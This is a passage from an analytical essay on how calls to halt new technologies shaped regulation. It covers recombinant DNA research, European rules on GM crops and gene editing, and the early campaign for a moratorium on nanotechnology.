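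In July 1975 the committee produced a draft that many biologists considered weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Nearly fifty of them signed a petition against it, and in December the committee adopted a stricter version. This is good evidence that the petitioners had influence, but they were moderates making a moderate demand for stronger containment.

Critics who wanted a halt got much less from NIH. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the group's Boston chapter called for an immediate moratorium on all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. It was to cover industry and biological warfare research as well as universities, and to last until three things had happened:

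- The country had democratic procedures for deciding about the research.
- The risks had undergone a fresh assessment.
- Scientists had developed alternative techniques that did not require new microorganisms.

This was far broader than the Berg letter, and it appeared after NIH had issued its guidelines, so it cannot have influenced them, though the group's earlier letter to Asilomar could have. The environmental organisation Friends of the Earth was another prominent critic of the research. Fredrickson insisted on public hearings about the draft guidelines, although many scientists were sceptical. The hearings gave Science for the People some of what it wanted, but the lawyers at Asilomar had also told the scientists that the public would have to be involved.

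### The Cambridge moratorium

Critics had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 1976 a local newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that needed stricter containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had often fought with Harvard and was furious to learn of the plan from the press. He called a public hearing for 23 June, which turned out to be the day NIH released its guidelines.

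According to *From Controversy to Cure*, a history of biotechnology in the Boston area, Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium on gene splicing. On 7 July the city council voted five to four for a three-month halt, which it later extended until it had decided on permanent rules. Science for the People complained at the time that the halt covered only P3 and P4 experiments and that other work was continuing at both universities, although some accounts say it covered all recombinant DNA research.

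The council also appointed nine residents to an Experimentation Review Board. None of them was a research scientist, though they included a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and a nurse who was also a social worker. Their main task was to decide whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. In December they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards.

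Vellucci still wanted a ban. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* describes how he lost that fight and then voted for the ordinance that let the research continue, which made the decision unanimous. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), passed on 7 February, everyone doing such research in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines. The council added several local requirements:

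- Every P3 experiment had to use organisms weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- Institutions had to train their staff, test the organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any had escaped into laboratory workers.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories.
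- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory.

The council also permanently banned any experiment that NIH considered more hazardous than those requiring P3 and EK2, though Cambridge's rules let most research proceed.

This is the clearest case in the history of recombinant DNA of a demand for a halt that ended in stricter regulation. The safeguards went beyond the federal rules and applied to private companies as well as universities with federal grants. Laboratories in most other American cities had only the NIH guidelines to follow. The dispute put the subject on the council's agenda, and the temporary halt gave the board time to study it.

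Vellucci's more extreme position may have made the safeguards look moderate, but this is less clear. After the five-to-four vote in July, the universities had reason to fear something worse than extra paperwork, and the unanimous vote in February suggests that both sides accepted the safeguards as a compromise. But the board had also spent months examining the evidence, and it might have recommended the same safeguards if Vellucci had asked only for an inquiry.

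The rules did not keep industry away either. In 1981 the council extended them, and The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes councillor Sandra Graham, who argued that private companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Scheffler (2025), a historian who studied how Greater Boston regulated recombinant DNA, notes that the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. A retrospective in Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debates with leading to the boom. That is possible, since companies like to know what the rules are, but Harvard and MIT would have been a strong attraction anyway.

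### Why Congress did not pass a law

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that received no federal money, and in 1977 members of Congress proposed to close that gap. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research regardless of who paid for it. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against his bill, and he withdrew his support that autumn.

The House of Representatives was still working on a bill the following year. One obstacle was whether federal standards should override stricter local ones, since some legislators wanted to leave cities free to set their own. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978 that Harvard was determined to have federal control of the standards, largely because of its friction with Cambridge. The city's moratorium had given the university a reason to want national regulation, mainly to protect itself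 from more local rules.

Meanwhile, the case for any law was weakening. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Most biotechnology companies were also following the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Herzog and Parson attribute this partly to the companies' wish to appear prudent and avoid the tighter limits in the congressional bills. If they are right, the bills influenced companies without passing, which made a law seem less necessary.

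### The rules loosen

Within months of the 1976 guidelines, evidence was accumulating that the Berg group and the NIH committee had overestimated the risks, but NIH did not substantially relax the guidelines until December 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, gives several reasons for the delay in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The guidelines included no clear procedure for revision, so any proposed change could look like a violation. The secretary of health, education and welfare took an active interest in the issue, and Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. By early 1979, even Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, thought the committee was becoming too slow and bureaucratic.

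On this account, the threat of legislation helped keep strict rules in place after many scientists had stopped believing in them. Critics outside NIH may therefore have had more effect on how long the rules lasted than on what the rules contained.

In its 1978 revision of the guidelines, NIH lowered many containment requirements but extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research. It also added people with a wider range of views to the advisory committee. The revision let the NIH director make exceptions to the outright prohibitions, a power that later caused trouble over field releases.

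NIH relaxed the rules much further in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. Walters observes that other industrialised countries loosened their rules at roughly the same time. This suggests that the new evidence on safety mattered more than anything specific to American politics, although governments also watched one another. US policy had become much more cautious by 1976, but most of that change was reversed within six years.

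### Did self-regulation work?

In Walters's view, scientists raised a reasonable concern before anyone had been harmed, adopted rules, and changed them as they learned more. He estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set research back by two or three years at most. Herzog and Parson add that millions of laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA have led to no hazardous incidents. That record suggests the technique is safe, but it doesn't show that the early precautions were needed, since the experiments might have been just as safe without them.

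Berg said in a television interview in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he had to choose again, according to the history magazine Distillations. By then scientists had faced a public outcry, threats of regulation and the temporary halt in Cambridge. Scientists who propose a moratorium to prevent outside control may instead draw attention to the subject and bring about more outside control.

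Other critics object to who made the decisions. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy lies in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in any of its rules. At a summit for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos described several competing views of the conference, including that it was a self-serving attempt to escape regulation and oversight (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine). The summit's organisers deliberately invited a wider range of people than Berg had in 1975.

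Some evidence supports the unflattering view. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, warned at Asilomar that the recommendations might harden into legislation. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke there, told public radio that most participants were more excited about the research than worried about its dangers (WBHM, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*). Berg chose who was invited, and the sessions were highly technical. The debate was about which experiments needed which kind of laboratory, and it left little room for the questions Science for the People raised about democratic control and biological warfare. The Cambridge board, which had no research scientists, was also asked a question about laboratory safety.

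However, the safety rules could still be serious even if scientists wanted to avoid legislation. Scientists accepted a worldwide pause and a requirement for containment facilities that many of them did not have. Congress also had independent reasons to drop the bills once the hazards looked smaller. The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because one is mainly about whether the laboratories were safe and the other about who had the right to decide.

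One practical disadvantage of leaving the matter to NIH was that its committee had been set up to deal with laboratories, and in the early 1980s scientists began asking for permission to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors.

### Rifkin and the ice-minus bacteria

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice form, which damages crops on cold nights. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, altered such bacteria so that they no longer made the protein. They wanted to spray these "ice-minus" bacteria on plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping to protect the plants from frost. NIH approved the test on 1 June 1983. It had approved two earlier field trials, of corn and of tomato and tobacco plants, but neither had gone ahead, so this would have been the first release under its rules.

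Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed much of genetic engineering, ran a small organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends. In September 1983 it and other groups and individuals sued NIH under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NIH had written an environmental impact statement for its original guidelines, but it did not cover deliberate release, which the guidelines then prohibited. The plaintiffs wanted the court to stop the Berkeley test and all similar approvals until NIH had done the missing analysis.

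Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted both requests in May 1984. He stressed in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984) that he was not competent to judge the science and was deciding only whether NIH had followed the law. The D.C. Circuit narrowed his order the following year. Its ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) kept the Berkeley test on hold until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, but lifted the ban on other approvals as too broad. The judges also warned that courts should stop any further release that NIH approved with so little attention to the environment.

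Rifkin had obtained a real moratorium, first on all NIH-approved releases and then on one. He could do this without persuading the public or officials that his position was reasonable, because NIH had neglected an existing law. To end the halt, NIH only had to produce an environmental assessment, which can be short and may conclude that there is no significant risk.

It is harder to establish whether the lawsuit also influenced wider regulation. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility for genetically engineered products among existing agencies. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would regulate foods and medicines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate microbes used as pesticides. The agencies would rely mainly on existing laws, whereas the European Community later wrote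 separate laws for genetically modified organisms.

The timing is compatible with some influence. In February 1984, five months after Rifkin's group sued, a House subcommittee criticised NIH for lacking the expertise and jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards. The subcommittee recommended a moratorium on release approvals until the government had created a review panel from several agencies. A White House working group began to plan the framework that spring, and the coordination between agencies that the government then set up was close to what the subcommittee had recommended.

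But companies would have needed clearer rules even if Rifkin had never gone to court. They were developing products that an NIH committee had no legal power to approve, and they had to know which agency did. The division of responsibility was also changing before the framework appeared. By March 1986 Rifkin's group was challenging a permit that the EPA had issued to a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences. The litigation may have made a clear system more urgent, but there is little sign that it made the system stricter. The framework contained no general requirement for the kind of environmental review Rifkin wanted.

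The effect on the experiment itself is much clearer. Scientists did not spray ice-minus bacteria on a field until April 1987, almost four years after NIH had approved the Berkeley test. Rifkin's legal approach failed in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), where his group argued that NIH had to supplement its old environmental impact statement for the guidelines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that new developments had not increased the risks beyond those NIH had already considered.

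## Did the campaign against genetically modified crops make strict European law the compromise?

American regulators fitted genetically modified (GM) crops into existing laws, but the European Community wrote a separate law. From 1990, its Directive 90/220 required companies to get approval before releasing or selling a genetically modified organism (GMO). Campaigners later demanded a moratorium, and several governments imposed one in practice. By 2003, the European Union had replaced the directive with much stricter rules.

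The stricter rules were a compromise in a fairly literal sense, because governments that were withholding approvals said which laws they wanted before they would grant them, and eventually got those laws. It is harder to say how much campaigners contributed, partly because Europe was also recovering from a food scandal. Britain is the easiest place to start because different groups there requested a narrow pause and a much broader one about seven months apart.

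### Two requests for a pause in Britain

The GM crops closest to sale in Britain could survive a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills most other plants. Farmers could spray a field after the crop had come up and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's statutory adviser on wildlife, feared that this would remove too many of the weeds that feed insects and birds. By July 1998 it had called for a three-year moratorium to allow time for research.

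SCIMAC, which represented companies along the GM supply chain, objected that English Nature had no new evidence, the farming news service FWi reported in *SCIMAC questions English Natures role* (1998). In October industry leaders rejected even a voluntary halt, and a European Commission spokesman warned that a British moratorium would breach European law, according to FWi's *GM crop moratorium looks unlikely* (1998).

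English Nature's chairman, Lady Young, told The Independent that it wanted to stop only those GM crops likely to damage the countryside. Twenty-nine groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, made a broader demand in February 1999 when they launched the Five Year Freeze. Times Higher Education reported that the campaign wanted five years with no commercial growing of GM crops, no imports of GM food or farm crops, and no patents on genetic resources for food. By 2001 the coalition had 120 member organisations, according to GMWatch's *Govt's record on GM fails to protect the environment and consumer choice* (2001).

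The idea of a five-year halt was in British politics before the Freeze coalition existed. The Liberal Democrats' policy paper *Keeping the Balance* (1999) records that the party adopted a five-year moratorium on commercial growing in September 1998. A parliamentary party was therefore already asking for more than English Nature was.

Ministers refused a formal moratorium but conceded a delay. In February 1999, after what FWi's *Government delays GM crops* (1999) called a week of intense pressure from campaigners, the environment minister, Michael Meacher, said that nobody would plant GM crops commercially until the government was convinced they posed no risk to wildlife. Five cabinet ministers wrote to Labour MPs that a moratorium would be illegal under European law. The industry had by then agreed to wait until spring 2000, but English Nature and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds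 told The Independent that this delay was too short for proper tests. In May a minister repeated in the House of Lords that the government could protect the environment without the moratorium English Nature wanted, and that it probably could not defend a general one in law (Hansard, 1999).

In November the industry agreed to wait three more years, until the government had finished its farm trials. McCarthy (1999), in *GM crops*, noted that this brought the delay to four years, the length English Nature was by then asking for, "to the initial annoyance of Tony Blair". In The Guardian, Brown (1999) called the agreement a victory for English Nature and the environment lobby, but some of that lobby disagreed. A spokesman for the Soil Association, which represents organic farming, said "We are not impressed" in edie's *Renewed attack on GM crops as UK extends trials*, and Greenpeace and Friends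 of the Earth wanted the trials stopped.

English Nature effectively got its moratorium, although the government never called it one. The Freeze cannot explain the content of the deal, because English Nature had asked for a pause before the coalition existed. But the coalition might help explain why companies that rejected a voluntary halt in October 1998 accepted a long one thirteen months later. If they feared that public anger would lead to five years without planting or imports, three years of trials were the better choice.

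But the companies were also giving up less by November 1999, because the crops they agreed not to plant were unlikely to be licensed. None of the crops in the trials had all the licences needed for commercial growing, and in June several European governments had said they would block new approvals. The surviving statements from ministers and companies do not show which consideration mattered more.

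### What the farm trials found

The Farm Scale Evaluations tested whether growing herbicide-tolerant GM crops would leave fewer wild plants and animals in the fields than ordinary intensive farming. *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* (Squire), written by one of the scientists, explains the design. The team split each field in two, and the farmer grew the GM variety with its matching herbicide in one half and a conventional variety with the usual herbicides in the other. Because weather and soils vary so much, the statisticians calculated that they needed 60 to 75 fields per crop.

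Researchers counted weeds, seeds, insects, spiders and slugs in fields of beet, maize and spring oilseed rape from 2000 to 2002. Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003), in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, reported the results for weeds:

| GM half compared with the conventional half | Beet and spring oilseed rape | Maize |
|---|---|---|
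| Weight of weeds late in the season | One-third to one-sixth as much | 82% more |
| Seeds shed by weeds | One-third to one-sixth as many | 87% more |
| Weed seeds in the soil afterwards | About 20% fewer | No detectable difference |

The effects came from the herbicides rather than the added genes. GM maize did better because conventional maize farmers used atrazine and related chemicals, which kill weeds so thoroughly that switching to another herbicide was an improvement. Differences between crop species were also larger than those between GM and conventional versions of the same crop. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* reported that campaigners on both sides claimed vindication.

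The maize comparison had a serious weakness because the European Union was phasing out atrazine. In March 2004 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and asked the government not to permit commercial planting until scientists had retested the crop, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, replied that independent scientists had since examined the problem in *Nature* and found that the results still held.

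Beckett's statement of 9 March, in Hansard (2004), set out the government's decision. Britain would oppose growing the tested GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU. It would accept the maize if farmers managed it as in the trials or in another harmless way, and if the company monitored changes in herbicide use on conventional maize. Beckett said there was no scientific case for either a "blanket approval" of GM or a "blanket ban". She presented case-by-case regulation as the middle course, much as the British academies did with nanotechnology four months later.

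Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, dropped its plan to do so. It said the government's conditions, whose details were still unspecified, would make its five-year-old variety uneconomic, according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. Strict rules may not have been the whole reason. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the director of CropGen, an industry lobby group, all told reporters that the variety may simply have been out of date, the Mail & Guardian reported. Britain had refused a ban and a formal moratorium and approved one crop in three, but it ended up with no commercial GM crops.

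The trials also shifted the burden of proof. The crops had already passed small-scale tests and much of the approval process, but after 1999 planting had to wait for evidence about wildlife. The shift was only partial, because taxpayers rather than the companies paid for most of that evidence.

Some opponents tried to stop the research. In 1999 Greenpeace organised a campaign to destroy trial crops, according to the UK Parliament briefing *GM Farm Trials*. Squire writes that the scientists lost very little data, but that the damage was hard on the farmers and distracted the public from a rare attempt to measure a technology's ecological effects before it went on sale. If the protesters had succeeded, ministers would have lacked the results they later used to reject two of the three crops.

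### How five governments could block approvals

Environmental groups had been asking for a worldwide moratorium on releasing GMOs since the 1980s. The EU stopped approving new GM products after October 1998, and member states made this a declared policy in Luxembourg in June 1999. Herzog and Parson, like many others, write that twelve states announced a suspension. But *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget), contains two declarations that differed in an important way.

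Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would take steps to have all new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules ensuring the labelling and traceability of GMOs and products made from them. This fits the definition of a moratorium, with a stated end condition. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would not authorise any GMO until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

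The second declaration could have been harder to satisfy than the first, although it sounds milder. Governments can tell when a labelling law has passed, but no study can show that a crop will never have an adverse effect, so a strict reading of the second declaration would have kept approvals on hold indefinitely.

The five had enough votes to block any approval in the Council, where national ministers meet. Approval needed a qualified majority, which 26 of the 87 votes could block under the rules of the time, and the five had 30. But Directive 90/220 let the European Commission approve a product itself if the Council failed to decide, so the five also needed the Commission not to act. In January 1997 it had approved an insect-resistant maize although most member states objected, and Austria and Luxembourg had responded by banning the maize. After 1998 the Commission chose not to use that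 power again until it could cite new laws in support.

According to European Voice (1999), ministers in the Council agreed to tighten Directive 90/220 rather than adopt the formal moratorium that France and Greece wanted. It also reported that officials expected approvals to stall until about 2002. edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* lists a ten-year limit on approvals, compulsory traceability and better labelling among the main changes. Ireland abstained, as did France and Italy, which had just demanded stricter rules. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reports that a commissioner then complained about member states' conduct.

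The Commission proposed revising the directive in early 1998, before the states' ultimatum, so the ultimatum can at most have made the final text stricter. The rules on labelling and tracing products made from GMOs are different, because the Commission drafted them after the five states had named them as their condition in 1999.

### The price of resuming approvals

The EU did what the states had asked through three laws. Directive 2001/18 replaced the old directive on the release of GMOs into the environment. It required companies to assess indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones, to monitor a crop after approval, and to apply again after at most ten years.

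The directive did not end the block. When it passed in early 2001, the five states, joined by Austria, said they would keep refusing approvals until the rules on labelling and traceability were in place. The Commission proposed these rules in July 2001, and the EU adopted them in September 2003:

- Regulation 1829/2003 created a single approval procedure for GM food and animal feed, with a scientific assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. Sellers had to label food made from GMOs even if no modified DNA remained in it, as with refined oil. The exception was accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient, slightly below the previous threshold of 1 percent.
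- Regulation 1830/2003 required every business in the supply chain to tell the next one that a product contained or came from GMOs, and to keep the records for five years.

In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, the first new GM product in more than five years. The order of events is good evidence of bargaining. The states set conditions for resuming approvals, refused to agree when only some had been met, and approvals resumed once the rest were. But some states were still unwilling to vote for GM crops. The Council failed to reach a majority on the sweetcorn, and the Commission used its power to decide alone. The new laws seem to have done more to give the Commission a defensible reason to overrule reluctant governments than to persuade them.

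The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that, despite the EU's denial, a general de facto moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay in violation of trade rules. It also found that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them.

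The complaint may have encouraged the Commission to restart approvals, but it came almost two years after the Commission proposed the labelling and traceability rules. The EU had already ended the general halt by the time of the ruling, and the strict laws stayed in force. Governments considering a moratorium could learn that an open law with stated requirements is easier to defend than a halt that officials deny.

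National bans proved harder to remove. In June 2005 the Council voted to uphold several that the Commission wanted to lift, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2005). The Commission eventually gave up on imposing a single policy on growing GM crops, and in 2010 it proposed letting each country decide. Ministers agreed four years later that a country could restrict or ban an approved crop for reasons other than health or the environment, such as land use or socioeconomic effects, according to the Council of the EU's *Consiliul Mediu, 12 iunie 2014* (2014).

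A 2015 EU law let member states opt out of growing GM crops. Within months, seventeen had done so for their whole territory, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and almost all of it is in Spain and Portugal. The EU does allow imports of many GM varieties, mostly for animal feed. Strict law was therefore the compromise on trade, while much of Europe ended up with something close to a ban on growing GM crops.

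Herzog and Parson judge that, given how divided the member states were, the de facto moratorium may have served the EU better than the available alternatives. They also conclude that the moratorium did little to resolve the dispute about risk. Many opponents distrusted the experts or objected for other reasons, and the EU could hardly organise research around a pause it would not acknowledge. They suggest that the moratorium may have worked by exhausting both sides until they retreated from absolute positions. The opt-outs fit that interpretation, since each side stopped trying to decide what the other could grow.

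### Would Europe have adopted strict rules anyway?

In March 1996 the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably passed to humans, after years of saying that beef was safe. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya and unlabelled. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. BSE gave people a reason to distrust officials who called a new food safe, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification.

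BSE also led to rules similar to those for GM food. The EU introduced compulsory tracing and labelling of beef between 1997 and 2000, and in 2002 it required all food businesses to record their suppliers and created the European Food Safety Authority. No campaign for a moratorium on beef technology prompted these measures, so some system for tracing GM ingredients would probably have come without the campaign against GM crops. The requirement to label oil with no detectable GM content is harder to explain by BSE alone, because it serves people who object to how a food was made.

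Supermarkets acted before legislators did. The British chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the following spring all its major competitors had made similar promises. *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, stresses the supermarkets' role and argues that activists succeeded in Europe partly because they found a weak point in the supply chain. Biotechnology companies had invested heavily in GM seed, but supermarkets had almost nothing to gain from it and could lose customers to rivals.

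On this account, supermarkets are only partly a rival explanation, because activists helped persuade them. The supermarkets' decisions explain the lack of GM food on European shelves better than any law. Those decisions may also have made legislation easier, because a retailer that promises GM-free products needs suppliers who can trace their ingredients.

National vetoes gave European campaigners another advantage, because they could block decisions in Brussels by convincing only a minority of governments. Green parties were in the governments of France, Germany and Italy by the end of 1998. If a central regulator could have approved crops alone, the same public opinion might have led to protests and hearings while approvals continued steadily.

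American critics sued, lobbied for labels and organised boycotts, but the Food and Drug Administration kept to its 1992 policy that most GM foods needed no special approval. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compares the United States, Britain and Germany. She argues that American regulators treated biotechnology as a source of products to judge by their measurable risks, while British regulators paid more attention to the process of modification and Germans debated it as a state-backed programme. She also argues that each country has its own way of deciding which experts and evidence to trust.

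The American case shows that a loud demand for a halt is not enough to produce strict law. It cannot show whether the demand was necessary in Europe, because the two places differed in too many ways: the United States had no comparable food scandal, no state with a veto over national approvals, and far more farmers already growing GM crops. Jasanoff's explanation also fits the original choice between old and new laws better than the sudden tightening after 1996, since national habits of reasoning do not change in three years.

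Campaigners probably made the rules stricter and helped bring about the halt, by turning general distrust into opposition to one technology and pressing supermarkets and ministers to act on it. There is much less evidence that the call for a moratorium made labelling more attractive by comparison. France and Greece did ask for a formal moratorium, and seven other states then signed something softer. But the block worked because it gave a few governments bargaining power, and it would have worked without any such contrast.

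### What did caution cost?

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more each year if they could grow GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever these offered an advantage. The estimate assumes that buyers would take the harvest, but many would not have, because European food companies had promised GM-free products. A British government study in 2003 concluded that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small and limited benefits, though later ones might offer more. Calculations of lost farm income also leave out any damage to wildlife, such as the farm trials found in beet and oilseed rape.

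Research declined too. The European Commission reported in 2003 that applications for GM field trials had fallen by 76 percent since 1998, and many companies told its researchers they had cancelled projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and cut 140 jobs in Europe. BASF said it did so because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. If that is right, milder laws would not have kept the business in Germany without a change in public opinion.

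The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, two agricultural economists, estimated in 2014 that delay in approving the rice had cost India about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade. (A life year is one year of healthy life, so preventing a child's death saves many of them.)

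Their figure depends on the assumption that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, found that breeders were still struggling years later to produce varieties that yielded as much as the rice that farmers already grew. They argue that opponents were not the main cause of the delay. If the crop was not ready, regulation did not cause the deaths during those years.

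Opposition did matter later. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeal court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and a local farmers' network sued. Even so, it is hard to blame European law for this. Asian governments made their own decisions, and Europe influenced them indirectly, through campaign groups and exporters' worries about selling to Europe. The delay probably did substantial harm, though well below the published estimate, and nobody has separated Europe's share from the rest.

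### Gene editing and the retreat from the 2001 rules

Newer methods let breeders change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants edited this way are GMOs under Directive 2001/18, so a small edit needs the same approval as adding a gene from a bacterium. Many plant scientists protested that breeders could produce the same change by exposing seeds to radiation, a method the directive exempts.

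The Commission proposed a separate law on these "new genomic techniques" in 2023. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2025, leaving formal adoption for 2026. It divides plants into two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. After authorities have verified this, the plants escape the GMO rules. Companies must label the seeds but not the food.
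- Category 2 covers all other plants made with these techniques. They still need a risk assessment, approval, traceability and food labels, and countries can opt out of growing them.

Plants that tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. English Nature objected to that trait in 1998, and negotiators were still excluding it in 2025. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

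For plants with small edits, the compromise has clearly moved back towards lighter regulation. The approval and food labels agreed in 2003 have given way in the 2025 compromise to a check of the plant's status and labels on seed. England, no longer bound by EU law, went further in 2023 with an act that lets companies sell such "precision-bred" plants without any special label. The EU has not changed its rules for crops with genes from other species, and no major institution is proposing to. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which once wanted a moratorium because they considered the law too weak, asked legislators during the negotiations to keep gene-edited plants under Directive 2001/18.

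## What did the call to halt nanotechnology change?

In mid-2002, while European governments were still blocking new GM crops, the ETC Group called for a halt to nanotechnology. The group, a small organisation in Winnipeg, Canada, had worked mainly on biotechnology for twenty years. It was now worried about engineered nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and coatings.

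No government adopted the general halt. Britain commissioned an expert study, the United States spent more on research, and companies and officials set up voluntary schemes that few firms joined. The European Union did write binding rules for nanomaterials, but it adopted the first in 2009, seven years after the call.

### Why size can change toxicity

Most definitions put engineered nanoparticles between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. They are made deliberately, unlike the nanoparticles people breathe in from smoke and exhaust fumes. Companies make them because familiar materials behave differently at this size. Titanium dioxide makes paint white, but as nanoparticles it is transparent and still blocks ultraviolet light, which makes it useful in sunscreen.

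One reason for the difference is surface area. A cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L², so a volume V cut into such cubes has a total surface of 6V/L. One cubic centimetre of material in a single cube has a surface of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide, the same material has a surface of 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a gram of nanoparticles can react far more than a gram of coarse powder, including with living tissue.

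Small particles can also reach places that larger ones cannot. The physicist John Ryan (2004) noted in *Nanotechnology* that researchers had found inhaled nanoparticles in the bloodstream, and that particles could travel along the nerve for smell into the brain. Nobody knew whether this did any harm. Shape may matter too. Carbon nanotubes, hollow threads of carbon, look somewhat like asbestos fibres. In 2008, researchers in Edinburgh found that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice, but short or tangled ones did not.

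The ETC Group (2003) supported its demand for a halt with a toxicity review by a Dr Howard, which concluded that there was considerable evidence that nanoparticles are toxic as a class, and that the material they are made from matters little. Later research has not supported that generalisation, because the hazard varies a great deal with material, coating and shape.

The stronger argument for new rules was about the law. The group pointed out in *Size Matters!* (2003) that regulators did not test a nano-sized ingredient if they had already approved the same substance in larger particles. If size can change toxicity, regulators may learn little about the new product from the earlier approval.

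### What exactly was the halt?

The ETC Group got its first evidence from scientists. In March 2002, researchers told a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals and could enter living cells. Someone there compared nanoscale carbon to "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos", according to ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002), which contained the first call for a moratorium. Pat Mooney, the group's director, told Semiconductor Digest (2002) that he was astonished by the "swarm of people" from companies and regulators who had downloaded the paper.

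What the group wanted to stop changed over the next year:

- **Mid-2002:** commercial production of new nanomaterials, with a global process to evaluate the technology. This is the wording that the Foresight Institute's *call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* quotes. The trade press described a halt to the manufacture of all nanomaterials until US agencies had tested them.
- **January 2003:** the same halt to commercial production, plus a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical use of tiny machines to build objects atom by atom.
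- **April 2003:** the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories.

*NanoGeoPolitics* (2005) restated the group's original demand as a halt to the release of manufactured nanoparticles until laboratories had protocols to protect workers, regulations took account of the materials' special characteristics, and someone had shown the materials to be safe. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the last, like the condition that seven European governments set for GM crops in 1999, may be impossible to meet.

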